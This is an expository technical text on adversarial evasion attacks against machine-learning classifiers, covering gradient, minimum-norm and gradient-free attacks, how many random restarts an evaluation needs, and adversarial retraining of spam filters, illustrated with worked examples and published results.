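For a linear score, the best attack under an L∞ budget changes every feature by the full budget, in whichever direction lowers the score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied the same rule to neural networks, with the gradient in place of the weights. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

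$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label, and the sign function gives +1, −1 or 0 for each feature. As before, the attack raises the loss as a proxy for lowering the score.

FGSM finds the optimal attack on a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when FGSM changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With changes of the same size, a neural network trained on all ten digits mislabeled 89.4% of the attacked images.

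For neural networks and other nonlinear scores, FGSM is only approximate. A score with two features shows what can go wrong:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3 - 4x_1 - x_2 + 5x_1x_2$$

Suppose the score is 3 − 4x₁ − x₂ + 5x₁x₂ and the input starts at (0, 0), where the score is 3. The attacker wants a negative score and has an L∞ budget of 1, so both features must stay between −1 and 1. At the start, the slope is −4 in the first feature and −1 in the second, so FGSM raises both features by 1. A linear score with these slopes would fall to −2, but at (1, 1) the product term adds 5, and the score is 3 again.

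### Many small steps

An attacker can take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced this as the "basic iterative" method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated it as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard optimization method, and also started it from random points within the budget. Each step has the form

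$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size. The projection Π moves the result to the nearest point within the budget. Under L∞, this just means cutting off any change larger than ε. Under L2, it means shrinking the whole change to length ε.

With a step size of 0.6, PGD evades the example classifier in two steps:

| | Input | Score | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ | Next input, before projection |
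|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 3 | −4 | −1 | (0.6, 0.6) |
| After step 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.8 | −1 | 2 | (1.2, 0) |
| After step 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | −4 | 4 | (1.6, −0.6) |

The first step goes in the same direction as FGSM and reaches (0.6, 0.6). There the slope in x₂ has become positive, so the second step lowers x₂. It also raises x₁ to 1.2, which exceeds the budget, so the projection reduces x₁ to 1. Two more steps lead to (1, −1), where the score is −5, the lowest value within the budget.

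The result depends on the step size. With a step of 0.9, PGD moves to (0.9, 0.9), where both slopes are positive, so the next step returns it to (0, 0) and it alternates between these two points forever. A step of 0.1 avoids this but makes slow progress, and after two steps the score is still 2.2.

PGD's result also depends on its starting point. From (−0.5, 1), PGD moves to the corner (−1, 1), where the score is 1. Every small change the budget allows from there raises the score, so PGD stays at this local minimum. Attackers therefore often run PGD several times from different starting points.

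### The choice of loss

Most networks are trained on the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. For two classes with score f, the loss equals log(1 + e^(−f)). Its gradient is the gradient of f times −1/(1 + e^f). This factor is always negative, so in exact arithmetic PGD takes the same steps whether it raises the loss or lowers the score.

On a computer, the two can give different results. Multiplying all the network's outputs by 100 changes neither the labels nor the adversarial examples. But the score at the start of the example is now 300, and the factor is about 10⁻¹³⁰. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the gradient of the loss rounds to zero. PGD then never leaves the starting point, while an attack that lowers the score directly takes the same steps as before. Croce and Hein (2020),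 in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out this weakness of cross-entropy and prove that rescaling doesn't affect their attack.

With more than two classes, the choice of objective also affects the direction of the search. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) studies support vector machines with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. Such a model's score is a sum of bumps centered on some of the training examples. A parameter γ sets how narrow the bumps are, and the score is almost flat between them.

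Han and Rubinstein's basic attack lowered the score of the model's current top class. This often lowered the runner-up's score as well, so the label didn't change. On MNIST digits with narrow bumps (γ = 0.5), the attack succeeded on only about 24% of images within 30 steps. They then lowered the ratio of the highest class score to the second highest, f₁/f₂, instead. The success rate rose to 100%, and the average size of a successful change stayed about the same.

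The gradient of the quotient suggests why this works:

$$\nabla \frac{f_1}{f_2} = \frac{1}{f_2}\left(\nabla f_1 - \frac{f_1}{f_2}\,\nabla f_2\right)$$

If the scores are 0.8 and 0.1, the attack puts eight times as much weight on raising the runner-up as on lowering the leader. The method assumes both scores are positive. On another set of digits, where the runner-up's score was negative, it raised the success rate only from 38% to 71%.

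Han and Rubinstein also attacked models with two classes, for which the quotient is useless because f₂ = −f₁. As γ rose from 0.05 to 0.5, making the bumps narrower, the basic attack's success in turning 1s into 2s fell from 100% to 1.5%, while accuracy stayed above 98%. They recommend choosing γ to make models more secure. But with ten classes, the models with γ = 0.5 also looked fairly secure until the attack's objective changed, so the two-class models may be easier to evade than they appear. The same doubt applies to the support vector machine in Kantchelian and colleagues' comparison, which also had an RBF kernel and was attacked only by gradient descent under L1, L2 and L∞.

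### Searching for the nearest adversarial example

PGD searches within a fixed budget, so an attacker who wants the nearest adversarial example has to run it for many budgets. Minimum-norm attacks avoid these repeated runs.

DeepFool treats the score as linear around the current input and moves to the nearest point where this linear approximation reaches zero. It repeats this until the label changes. In the two-feature example, under L∞, the starting score is 3 and the sizes of the slopes add up to 5, so DeepFool changes each feature by 3/5 = 0.6 and reaches (0.6, 0.6). There the score is 1.8 and the sizes of the slopes add up to 3, so it changes each feature by another 0.6. This takes it to (1.2, 0), where the score is −1.8, so DeepFool stops.

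This adversarial example is at a distance of 1.2, but the nearest one, at about (0.53, −0.53), is less than half as far away. DeepFool searches for the shortest way across the boundary from its current point, and after the first step it doesn't use the original input.

Croce and Hein designed their fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) to correct this. At each step, FAB finds the point on the approximate boundary nearest the current input and the point nearest the original input, then moves to a weighted average of the two. Whenever the label changes, it moves a tenth of the way back toward the original input and continues from there.

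At (0.6, 0.6), the approximate boundary is the line 1.2 − x₁ + 2x₂ = 0. The nearest point on it is (1.2, 0) from the current input but (0.4, −0.4) from the original one. With a weight of 10% on the latter, FAB moves to (1.12, −0.04), which already evades the classifier. Three more rounds reduce the distance from 1.12 to 0.70. (This leaves out a slight overshoot that FAB adds to each step.)

The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimizes a weighted sum, as Szegedy and colleagues' attack did:

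$$d(x, x') + c \cdot g(x')$$

The penalty g(x') is the amount by which the target class's score falls short of the highest other score, or zero if the target class is ahead. The attack uses the network's raw outputs (logits) instead of probabilities, which avoids the vanishing gradients of cross-entropy. If the weight c is too small, the search stays close to the original input and never changes the label, while if c is too large, it may settle farther away than necessary.

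The attack therefore runs a complete search for each of many values of c, so it can take thousands of steps. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) saves time by adjusting the weight during a single search. All these methods can still end at a local minimum.

### Changing one feature at a time

Gradient steps don't suit features that take only a few values, such as whether a word is present, so Li and colleagues use a method called coordinate greedy. It picks a feature at random, tries every value it can take, and keeps the one that gives the lowest sum of the score and a penalty for modifying the message. It repeats this until the sum hardly improves. If the final message still doesn't pass the filter, the method returns the original.

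Coordinate greedy can miss attacks that require two changes at once. Suppose the attacker minimizes a message's score plus 0.5 for each edit, and the score starts at 1. Adding both an order number and the recipient's name lowers the score by 3, but adding only one of them leaves it unchanged. The total is 1 at the start, 1.5 after either edit, and 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 after both. Coordinate greedy tries one edit at a time, so it rejects each edit and never finds the pair.

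An approximate attack can still be more effective than a person. Li and colleagues used data from an experiment in which people rewrote ten spam and phishing emails to get them past a filter. The people were much less effective than the automated attacks.

Tree ensembles have no useful gradient, even when their features are continuous, because the score stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold. Kantchelian and colleagues' approximate attack repeatedly changes the single feature that lowers the score most, until the label changes. It tries to change as few features as possible, so it applies only to the L0 distance.

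Finding the best feature to change is the slow part. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with up to 15 tests each has up to 15,000 thresholds that a change to a single feature could cross, so trying every possibility would mean running all 1,000 trees about 15,000 times.

Kantchelian and colleagues avoid this with symbolic prediction, which goes through each tree once and records the single change, if any, that would lead to each leaf. Suppose a tree tests whether x₁ > 0.5 and then whether x₂ > 0.3, and the input is (0.2, 0.1). Raising x₁ leads to one leaf and raising x₂ to another. Reaching the leaf where both tests are true would take two changes, so the method skips it. It then adds up each change's effects on all the trees and picks the best change. The running time is roughly proportional to the number of tests in the ensemble, apart from a logarithmic factor. The method was fast enough to produce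 more than 11 million attacked images while training a single model.

### Search without gradients

Some attackers can see a model's scores but not its gradients, and some models have gradients that point in unhelpful directions. In both cases, an attacker can try random changes and keep those that lower the score. Square Attack, a widely used method for images, changes the pixels in a randomly placed square at each step and shrinks the square as the search continues.

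In the two-feature example, an attacker who tries random corners has a 1/4 chance of finding the best one, (1, −1), on each attempt. The slopes at the starting point favor a different corner, but this doesn't affect the odds. An image has far too many corners for random guessing, so the attacker has to build up a good change gradually, which takes many queries.

If the attacker can see only the model's label, they can start from an input that the model already gets wrong. They then make random moves that bring it closer to the original, keeping each move that leaves the label wrong. Matyasko and Chau note that gradient attacks are almost always more precise than these methods, but that gradient-free attacks often do better when a defense obscures the gradients.

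### The measured gap

Marro and Lombardi measured how close approximate attacks come to the optimum on small networks. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, they trained three network designs in three ways: ordinary training, training on PGD attacks, and PGD training with adjustments that make exact solvers faster. They then attacked 2,241 digits and 2,269 photographs with seven methods and kept the nearest adversarial example any of them found. They used the exact solver MIPVerify to compute the true minimum distance under L∞, and released all the results as a dataset called UG100.

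On average, the distances from the pool of seven methods were 4.09% too large on MNIST and 2.21% too large on CIFAR-10. Individual methods did much worse:

| Method | Average excess distance, MNIST | Average excess distance, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
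| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Uniform random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| Pool of all seven | 4.09% | 2.21% |

(The basic iterative method found no adversarial example at any distance for about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images, and its average leaves these out.)

The pool's error is less than half that of the best single method on both datasets, so different methods must do well on different images. The pool's averages were the same without FGSM and random noise.

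The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a misclassified input and follows the decision boundary toward the original. On CIFAR-10, the distances it found were on average 509% larger than the optimum, which seems to be due to poorly chosen settings. With 200 larger steps instead of 5,000 very small ones, the average excess was 51%. The pool of attacks as a whole was less sensitive to settings. A faster version of the pool took about eight hours on one desktop computer and found distances 4.65% larger than the optimum on MNIST and 2.04% larger on CIFAR-10.

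Overestimating distances by a few percent would have little effect on most measurements of robust accuracy. If an attack's distances were always exactly 4% too large, a test with budget ε would give the wrong result only for images whose true distance was between about 0.96ε and ε. The actual errors vary from image to image, but Marro and Lombardi found that a straight line fitted to the pool's distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the true distances. Correcting the pool's distances with this line could make some of them smaller than the true distances, so they would no longer be guaranteed upper bounds.

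Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, had earlier found larger errors for a single method, the Carlini–Wagner attack. They tested it on a digit-classification network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, using Reluplex to find the true minimum distortion. Under L∞, Reluplex finished 38 of 90 searches, and the attack was within about 12% of the optimum on average. But in many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found.

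In the most extreme cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting point slightly toward that example, gradient descent found it. Moving the starting point in a random direction didn't help much.

### Why the gap may be larger elsewhere

The networks in UG100 had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and the experiment still took about 45,000 core-hours, or more than five years on a single processor core. To keep exact attacks feasible, Marro and Lombardi accepted networks with low accuracy, between 32% and 56% on CIFAR-10.

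Even then, MIPVerify couldn't always prove that it had found the minimum. Marro and Lombardi left out these cases, which made up 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 examples on average, and 44% for one network. The attacks may have done worse on these images, since they were hard for the solver. The researchers also spent about three months tuning the attacks by hand, so someone who ran the same methods with default settings on a new model might get worse results.

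PGD training also increased the pool's average error for all six network designs compared with ordinary training, in the worst case from 4.5% to 8.8%. But Carlini and colleagues found about the same average error on their digit network with and without PGD training.

For large networks, nobody can compute the optimum for a whole test set, so there is no comparable measurement. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many starting points on larger networks and found similar final losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Even if they are right, gradient-based attacks could miss a much better adversarial example, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't rule this out.

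Marro and Lombardi caution that their results may not hold for other defended models. None of the networks in UG100 had a defense designed to make attacks fail. Han and Rubinstein's success rates of 24% and 100% on the same kind of model show how misleading a single attack can be when the gradients are unhelpful. Using a pool of attacks reduces this risk, because a defense that stops one method may not stop the others. But several methods in the pool depend on gradients, so a defense that hides gradients could make most of the pool fail.

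## How much do random restarts guarantee?

A single PGD run can get stuck at a local minimum, so attackers often add random restarts, which repeat the search from new random starting points within the budget. The attack succeeds if at least one run does. The guarantee restarts can give depends on q, the probability that a single run succeeds on a given input.

If the starting points are independent, L runs all fail with probability (1 − q)^L. To bring this below some small δ, the attacker needs about

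$$L \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{q}$$

runs. With q = 0.01, about 300 runs give 95% confidence of finding an adversarial example for one input.

A tester usually wants to cover a whole test set. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, each with q of at least 0.01, and the tester accepts a 5% chance of missing an adversarial example on at least one of them. By the union bound, the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the inputs' separate chances, so keeping each below 0.05/1,000 is enough. This takes ln(20,000)/0.01, or about 990 runs per input, which is 3.3 times the roughly 300 runs needed to test a single input with the same 5% chance of a miss.

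The union bound holds even if the results for different inputs are correlated, so the tester can reuse the same random starting changes for every image. But the runs on each input must be independent. If a script resets its random seed to the same value before each run, it repeats the same search, and 300 runs provide no more evidence than one.

The number of runs needed depends much more on q, which the tester doesn't know, than on the confidence level. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.75% only doubles the number of runs, while a q that is a thousand times smaller requires a thousand times as many.

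### Basins of attraction

For a given search method, q is the share of starting points from which the search reaches an adversarial example. These starting points form the basin of attraction of the adversarial examples. We can calculate the basin's size for the two-feature classifier from the previous section, whose score is 3 − 4x₁ − x₂ + 5x₁x₂, with both features between −1 and 1.

Suppose PGD takes very small steps. It raises x₁ while x₂ is below 0.8 and lowers it while x₂ is above. It raises x₂ while x₁ is below 0.2 and lowers it while x₁ is above. Both features change at the same speed, so if both are rising or both are falling, x₂ − x₁ stays constant until one crosses its threshold. So every run that starts with x₂ − x₁ below 0.6 ends at (1, −1), where the score is −5 and the attack succeeds. Every run that starts with a larger difference ends at (−1, 1), where the score is 1 and the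 attack fails.

The failing starting points form a triangle with an area of 0.98, out of a total area of 4. So the chance q that a single run succeeds is 75.5%, and three runs all fail 1.5% of the time.

The basin can become tiny when there are more features. Take 50 separate copies of this pair of features, add up their scores, and set the threshold so that the label changes only if all 50 pairs end at (1, −1). PGD moves each pair independently, so a run succeeds with probability q = 0.755⁵⁰, or about 8 in 10 million. The attacker would need about 3.8 million runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. With 392 pairs, which have 784 features in total, the same as the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, q is about 10⁻⁴⁸.

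Yet an attacker who knows this classifier's structure can find the best attack almost immediately by trying the four corners for each pair separately. A small q can therefore mean that the search is poorly suited to the classifier, even when the classifier is neither robust nor hard to attack.

### What a hundred failed runs show

Suppose 100 independent runs on an input all fail. If the chance q that a run succeeds were 3%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that q is below about 3%. In general, if L runs all fail, the tester can conclude with the same confidence that q is below about 3/L. For a test set of 1,000 inputs, the union bound raises this limit to about 9.9/L if the 95% confidence must cover all the surviving inputs at once.

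But a bound on q doesn't show that no adversarial example exists. On the classifier with 50 pairs, all 100 runs would fail more than 99.99% of the time. Ten times as many runs make the bound ten times smaller, but no number of failed runs brings it to zero. The bound also applies only to the search the tester ran. A search with another loss or step size has different basins, so its q may be much larger.

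In principle, restarts could become exact if inputs have limited precision and a run can start at any allowed input. A run may then start on an adversarial example by luck, so q is positive whenever one exists. But this is only random guessing, which is hopeless for images.

### Why no fixed recipe is enough

Complexity theory makes it very unlikely that a number of restarts that grows polynomially with the size of the network would be enough for every classifier.

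The argument uses RP, the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with errors in only one direction. The algorithm always answers "no" when the correct answer is "no", and it answers "yes" with probability at least 1/2 when the correct answer is "yes".

If polynomially many restarts found an adversarial example with probability at least 1/2 whenever one existed, for every ReLU network and input, then NP would equal RP, which most researchers doubt for much the same reasons that they doubt P = NP. We could decide whether an evasion exists by running the restarts and answering "yes" only if one succeeded. A "yes" would never be wrong, because we can quickly check an attack by running the network on it, so evasion would belong to RP. Since evasion is NP-complete for these networks, every problem in NP would then belong to RP too. RP is contained in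 NP, because a sequence of random choices that leads to "yes" is a short proof that "yes" is correct, so the two classes would be equal.

If NP and RP differ, then for any polynomial number of restarts L there are networks and inputs where an adversarial example exists but q is below about 0.7/L. The argument doesn't depend on the details of PGD, so it also covers better local searches and well-chosen starting points, as long as each run takes polynomial time. Like the other hardness results, it concerns the worst case, so experiments are needed to find out how many restarts a trained network requires.

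### Logit pairing

The clearest demonstration concerns three training methods that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018. All three act on the logits, the network's raw outputs. Adversarial logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of an image and those of its attacked version. Clean logit pairing does the same for pairs of unattacked images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing are much faster because they don't compute attacks during training, and they appeared to give substantial robustness.

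Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, retrained such models and attacked them with PGD on 1,000 test images per dataset. On MNIST, the usual settings were 40 steps of 2.55 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, with an L∞ budget of 76.5. After searching over settings, they switched to 200 steps of 50, and then added 10,000 restarts. This is how robust accuracy changed:

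| Training method | Usual settings, 1 run | Tuned settings, 1 run | Tuned settings, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Training on PGD attacks only | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

For logit squeezing, tuning the attack's steps and adding restarts each lowered accuracy under attack by more than 30 percentage points, but neither alone would have shown the model's full weakness. A single run of SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from random samples instead of computing them directly, still left accuracy at 54.1%.

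To see why restarts mattered, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss each of the 10,000 runs reached on individual images for the model trained with clean logit pairing. A loss above ln 10 ≈ 2.3 guarantees an error, because the correct digit then has a probability below 1/10 and some other digit must have a higher one. On some images, only a few runs exceeded this loss. Plots of the loss around the images also showed many local maxima where a search could get stuck. The training had shrunk the regions from which a search reaches an adversarial example without removing the examples themselves.

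The model trained on PGD attacks resisted attack much better, but 88.0% is still only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. With 10,000 runs on each of 1,000 images, the formula above gives an upper bound on q of about 0.1% for every image on which all the runs failed.

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the stronger attack also changed which model looked best. Under the usual settings, a model that Kannan and colleagues had released, trained with adversarial logit pairing, kept 31.8% accuracy, while a model that Mosbach and colleagues trained on targeted PGD attacks kept 25.5%. With tuned steps and 100 restarts, the released model fell to 3.6% and the other to 16.3%.

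### Flat curves

Testers often add steps or restarts until accuracy stops falling, then treat the result as close to the true robust accuracy. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) reported a case where this would have been misleading in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They trained a network on attacked ImageNet images, then fine-tuned it on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Its robust accuracy was 57.4% against the 20-step attack in their main tests and 57.2% against a 100-step attack, so the search seemed to have converged. Marius Mosbach then attacked the network with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and its accuracy was 52.9%.

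Mosbach used a subset of 1,000 test images, and the choice of images may explain part of the 4.3-point difference. But the standard error for a sample of this size is only about 1.6 percentage points. Adding more steps had little effect because a run that has settled at a local optimum stays there.

Accuracy can also stop falling with more restarts even though a stronger attack would lower it further. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with logit squeezing and random noise. Under PGD on the cross-entropy loss, its accuracy fell from 52.3% with one run to 49.86% with eight, and a ninth run changed nothing. But when they used a loss based on the logits and increased the number of steps from 20 to 1,000, accuracy fell from 49.73% to 40.94%. The network had looked more robust than one trained on PGD attacks under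 the 20-step attacks, but they acknowledged that it was less robust under the stronger attack.

A flat curve can also come from differences between inputs. Suppose q is 0.5 for half of the test images and 0.0001 for the other half. After nine runs, the attack has broken almost all of the easy images and almost none of the hard ones, so accuracy is about 50%. After 100 runs, accuracy is still 49.5%, and the curve looks flat. But none of the images is robust, so accuracy falls to 45% after 1,000 runs and 18% after 10,000. Using the average q of about 0.25 in the formula would give 7.5% accuracy after nine runs. The formula applies to one input at a time, and using an average q overestimates how many inputs the restarts will break.

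*MemLoss* (2025), which presents a way to reuse attacked images in training, reports that more steps or restarts reduced the robust accuracy of its CIFAR-10 model only slightly. The paper concludes that the attack was close to its full strength and that the model didn't have misleading gradients. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but accuracy would also fall only slightly if many images had very small basins. The paper's tests with AutoAttack, a standard collection of different attacks, are better evidence.

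Other recent papers use a few restarts to check comparisons between models. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) compared image models that use ordinary attention with models that subtract one attention map from another. Three restarts per input made the attacks succeed more often on both kinds but didn't change how the two kinds compared. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 encoders (networks that turn an input into a list of features) by robustness to 10-step PGD. The rankings with one restart and with five correlated above 0.97.

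Such checks are useful if restarts lower every model's accuracy by similar amounts. They are less reassuring if one model has much smaller basins than the others, since five runs will rarely find a basin that contains a thousandth of the starting points.

The result also depends on how testers combine the runs. They usually count an input as broken if any run breaks it. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which tests programs that steer several agents through a grid, instead reports the lowest of the agents' five success rates, each from 30 episodes. This can hide much of the damage. If five runs each defeated a different 10% of the episodes, every success rate would be 90%, but only half of the episodes would withstand all five runs.

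### More steps or more runs

A tester with a fixed amount of computing time has to choose between a few long runs and many short ones. Let q(s) be the chance that a run of s steps succeeds. With T steps in total, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - \big(1 - q(s)\big)^{T/s}$$

Suppose a run of 100 steps succeeds 30% of the time. If a run of 20 steps succeeds 10% of the time, five short runs are a better use of the same 100 steps, with a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. But if a short run succeeds only 2% of the time, because 20 steps are rarely enough to reach the boundary, that chance falls below 10%, and the single long run is better.

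*WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) compared restarts with longer runs on a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had trained on PGD attacks. One 20-step run left the network's accuracy at 47.04%. Ten such runs reduced it to 45.21%, and a single 100-step run reduced it to 45.29% with at most half as many steps in total. On Hendrycks and colleagues' network, however, restarts made the attack stronger while extra steps had almost no effect, so neither choice is reliable without testing both.

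Chiang and colleagues also proposed adding randomness within a run. Their attack multiplies each pixel's step by a new random factor at every iteration, without changing the average step size. In the earlier two-feature example, PGD with a step of 0.9 alternated between two points forever, which random factors would prevent. On the CIFAR-10 network, 20 random steps reduced accuracy to 45.92%, about 1 point lower than 20 ordinary steps did. This advantage almost disappeared with 100 steps, but on an MNIST network it was still nearly 1 point with 500.

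### Choosing where to start and what to aim for

Random starting points may differ in every pixel and still produce almost the same classifier outputs. Random noise changes a network's outputs much less than an adversarial change of the same size does, so many runs begin with similar scores and move toward the same wrong class. An attacker can get more varied starting points by using the first few steps to push the outputs in a random direction, then starting the attack from there.

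Croce and Hein's minimum-norm attack, FAB, uses the results of earlier runs to choose where later ones start. The first run starts at the original input. Each later run starts at a random point half as far from the original as the nearest adversarial example found so far. The runs are not independent, so the chance that all L of them fail need not be (1 − q)^L. It is still at most (1 − q)^L if every run succeeds with probability at least q, whatever happened in the earlier ones.

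A better search can be worth more than many restarts. Croce and Hein compared attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, with five budgets for each norm. Average robust accuracy was:

| Norm | PGD, 100 runs | FAB, 10 runs | FAB, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 46.07% | 46.18% | 45.47% |
| L2 | 44.94% | 36.41% | 35.57% |
| L1 | 49.51% | 33.26% | 29.46% |

Under L2 and L1, ten runs of FAB found far more adversarial examples than a hundred runs of PGD. Under L∞ the two were almost equal. Extra runs of FAB helped most under L1, where they lowered the average by nearly 4 points.

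Attackers can also give each run a different target class. Suppose a picture of a dog has adversarial examples that the network labels "cat" but none that it labels "horse", and 98% of random starts lead toward "horse". Each run of an untargeted attack then succeeds with probability q of at most 0.02, so the attack needs at least 149 runs for 95% confidence. With ten classes, nine targeted runs cover every wrong class, including "cat".

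Attacking every wrong class takes more runs as the number of classes grows. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it takes 999 runs per picture, and restarts for each class multiply that number. Croce and Hein therefore target only the classes with the highest scores, starting with the runner-up and moving to the next class at each restart. In a later evaluation, targeting the top ten classes almost always found more adversarial examples than ordinary FAB on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, while ordinary FAB was almost always better on MNIST. Targeting only the top classes can miss an adversarial example if the easiest class to reach starts with a low score.

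### Classifiers with random outputs

Some defenses add random noise inside the classifier, so the same input can get different labels on different runs. Restarts can then lower the measured accuracy without finding a better attack. Suppose a classifier mislabels an unchanged image 1% of the time, and the tester counts the image as broken after any error. Even if the attack changes nothing, the image has a 63% chance of being counted as broken within 100 runs and a 95% chance within 300. These are the same numbers as in the restart formula, but q is now the chance that the classifier mislabels the unchanged image.

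Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*. Their classifier adds noise to its internal features, takes a majority vote over 100 noisy predictions, and can reject an image if the vote is too close. They pointed out that the classifier will probably reject even a clean image at least once if it is tested often enough. For tests with several attacks per image, they therefore drew one set of noise vectors and reused it throughout. With the noise fixed and rejection switched off, going from one attack run to ten lowered accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images only from 54.61% to 54.57%.

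Fixing the noise makes the classifier deterministic, so a successful run again finds a specific input that the classifier gets wrong. But that input may fool the classifier only with those noise vectors. To estimate how often it fools the deployed classifier, a tester should choose the attacked input using one set of random draws and measure accuracy on new ones.

Whether accidental errors should count depends on the threat model. If the attacker has a single attempt, counting them exaggerates the danger. But a spammer who can send the same message 300 times needs only one copy to get through, so the 95% is a real success rate for that attacker. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that defenders should avoid randomness where possible if attackers know the model. They also found evidence that making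 a defense deterministic simplifies testing and doesn't weaken a defense that is truly robust.

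## What does retraining on approximate attacks guarantee?

Companies that run spam filters usually retrain them periodically on new spam. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, call this a weak solution, because spammers adapt quickly and labeling new messages is expensive. A defender can instead compute attacks on the filter and add them to the training data before any spammer uses them. A single round of this helps little, because retraining moves the decision boundary and makes new attacks possible.

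Li and colleagues therefore alternate between attacking and retraining until they find no new attacks. Their algorithm, RAD (retraining with adversarial examples), works with any learning method and any attack oracle:

1. Train a classifier on the original data and all the attacks collected so far.
2. Run the oracle against this classifier on every original malicious example.
3. Add each attacked version to the training data, labeled as malicious, unless the same example has already produced it.
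4. If step 3 added anything, go back to step 1. Otherwise, stop and return the classifier.

If the oracle finds no worthwhile evasion, it returns the original example, which is already in the training data.

Suppose a filter has one feature, the number of suspicious words in a message. The training data contain legitimate messages with 1 and 2 such words and spam with 8 and 9. Training puts the threshold halfway between the closest examples of the two classes, so the filter flags messages with more than 5 suspicious words. A spammer can remove up to 3 of these words from a message without ruining the advertisement. This gets the message with 8 past the filter, since it now has 5, but the one with 9 still has 6 and is flagged. RAD adds a spam message with 5 suspicious words to the training data and retrains, which lowers the threshold to 3.5. The spammer can no longer get either message through,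 so RAD stops.

Every round except the last adds at least one new attack, so RAD must stop eventually if the number of possible attacks is finite. That number can be very large, since even 30 yes-or-no features allow about a billion different messages, but RAD needed only 5 to 20 rounds in Li and Vorobeychik's experiments. With continuous features, RAD may never stop, because each attack can differ slightly from all earlier ones, but the defender can limit the number of rounds. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which trains a text model to resist short phrases that cause errors, ended a similar loop after 100 rounds, when the model's accuracy under attack had reached about 48% and was still rising overall. The guarantee described next doesn't apply to a loop that ends this way, because the oracle might still find attacks on the final model that aren't in the training data.

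### Why the training loss is an upper bound

Let θ stand for the classifier's parameters, and let Nᵢ be the set of attacks collected from malicious example xᵢ, together with xᵢ itself. The training loss in the last round is

$$T(\theta) = \sum_{\text{benign } i} \ell(g_\theta(x_i), -1) \; + \sum_{\text{malicious } i} \; \sum_{x' \in N_i} \ell(g_\theta(x'), +1) \; + \; \text{regularization}$$

The adversarial risk A(θ) is the same expression, except that each malicious example contributes only one term, the loss on the attack O(θ, xᵢ) that the oracle finds against this classifier.

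When RAD stops with parameters θ̂, every attack that the oracle finds against θ̂ is already in the training data. The training loss therefore includes a term for each of these attacks. It also includes terms for the older attacks, but a loss is never negative, so leaving them out can only lower the total. What remains is the adversarial risk of θ̂, which gives

$$\min_\theta A(\theta) \;\le\; A(\hat\theta) \;\le\; T(\hat\theta)$$

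Li and colleagues state this result for the two ends of the chain, which shows that RAD minimizes an upper bound on the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can have. The middle term is more useful to a defender because it concerns the classifier that RAD returns. If that classifier makes no errors on the final training data, the oracle can't evade it starting from any malicious training example.

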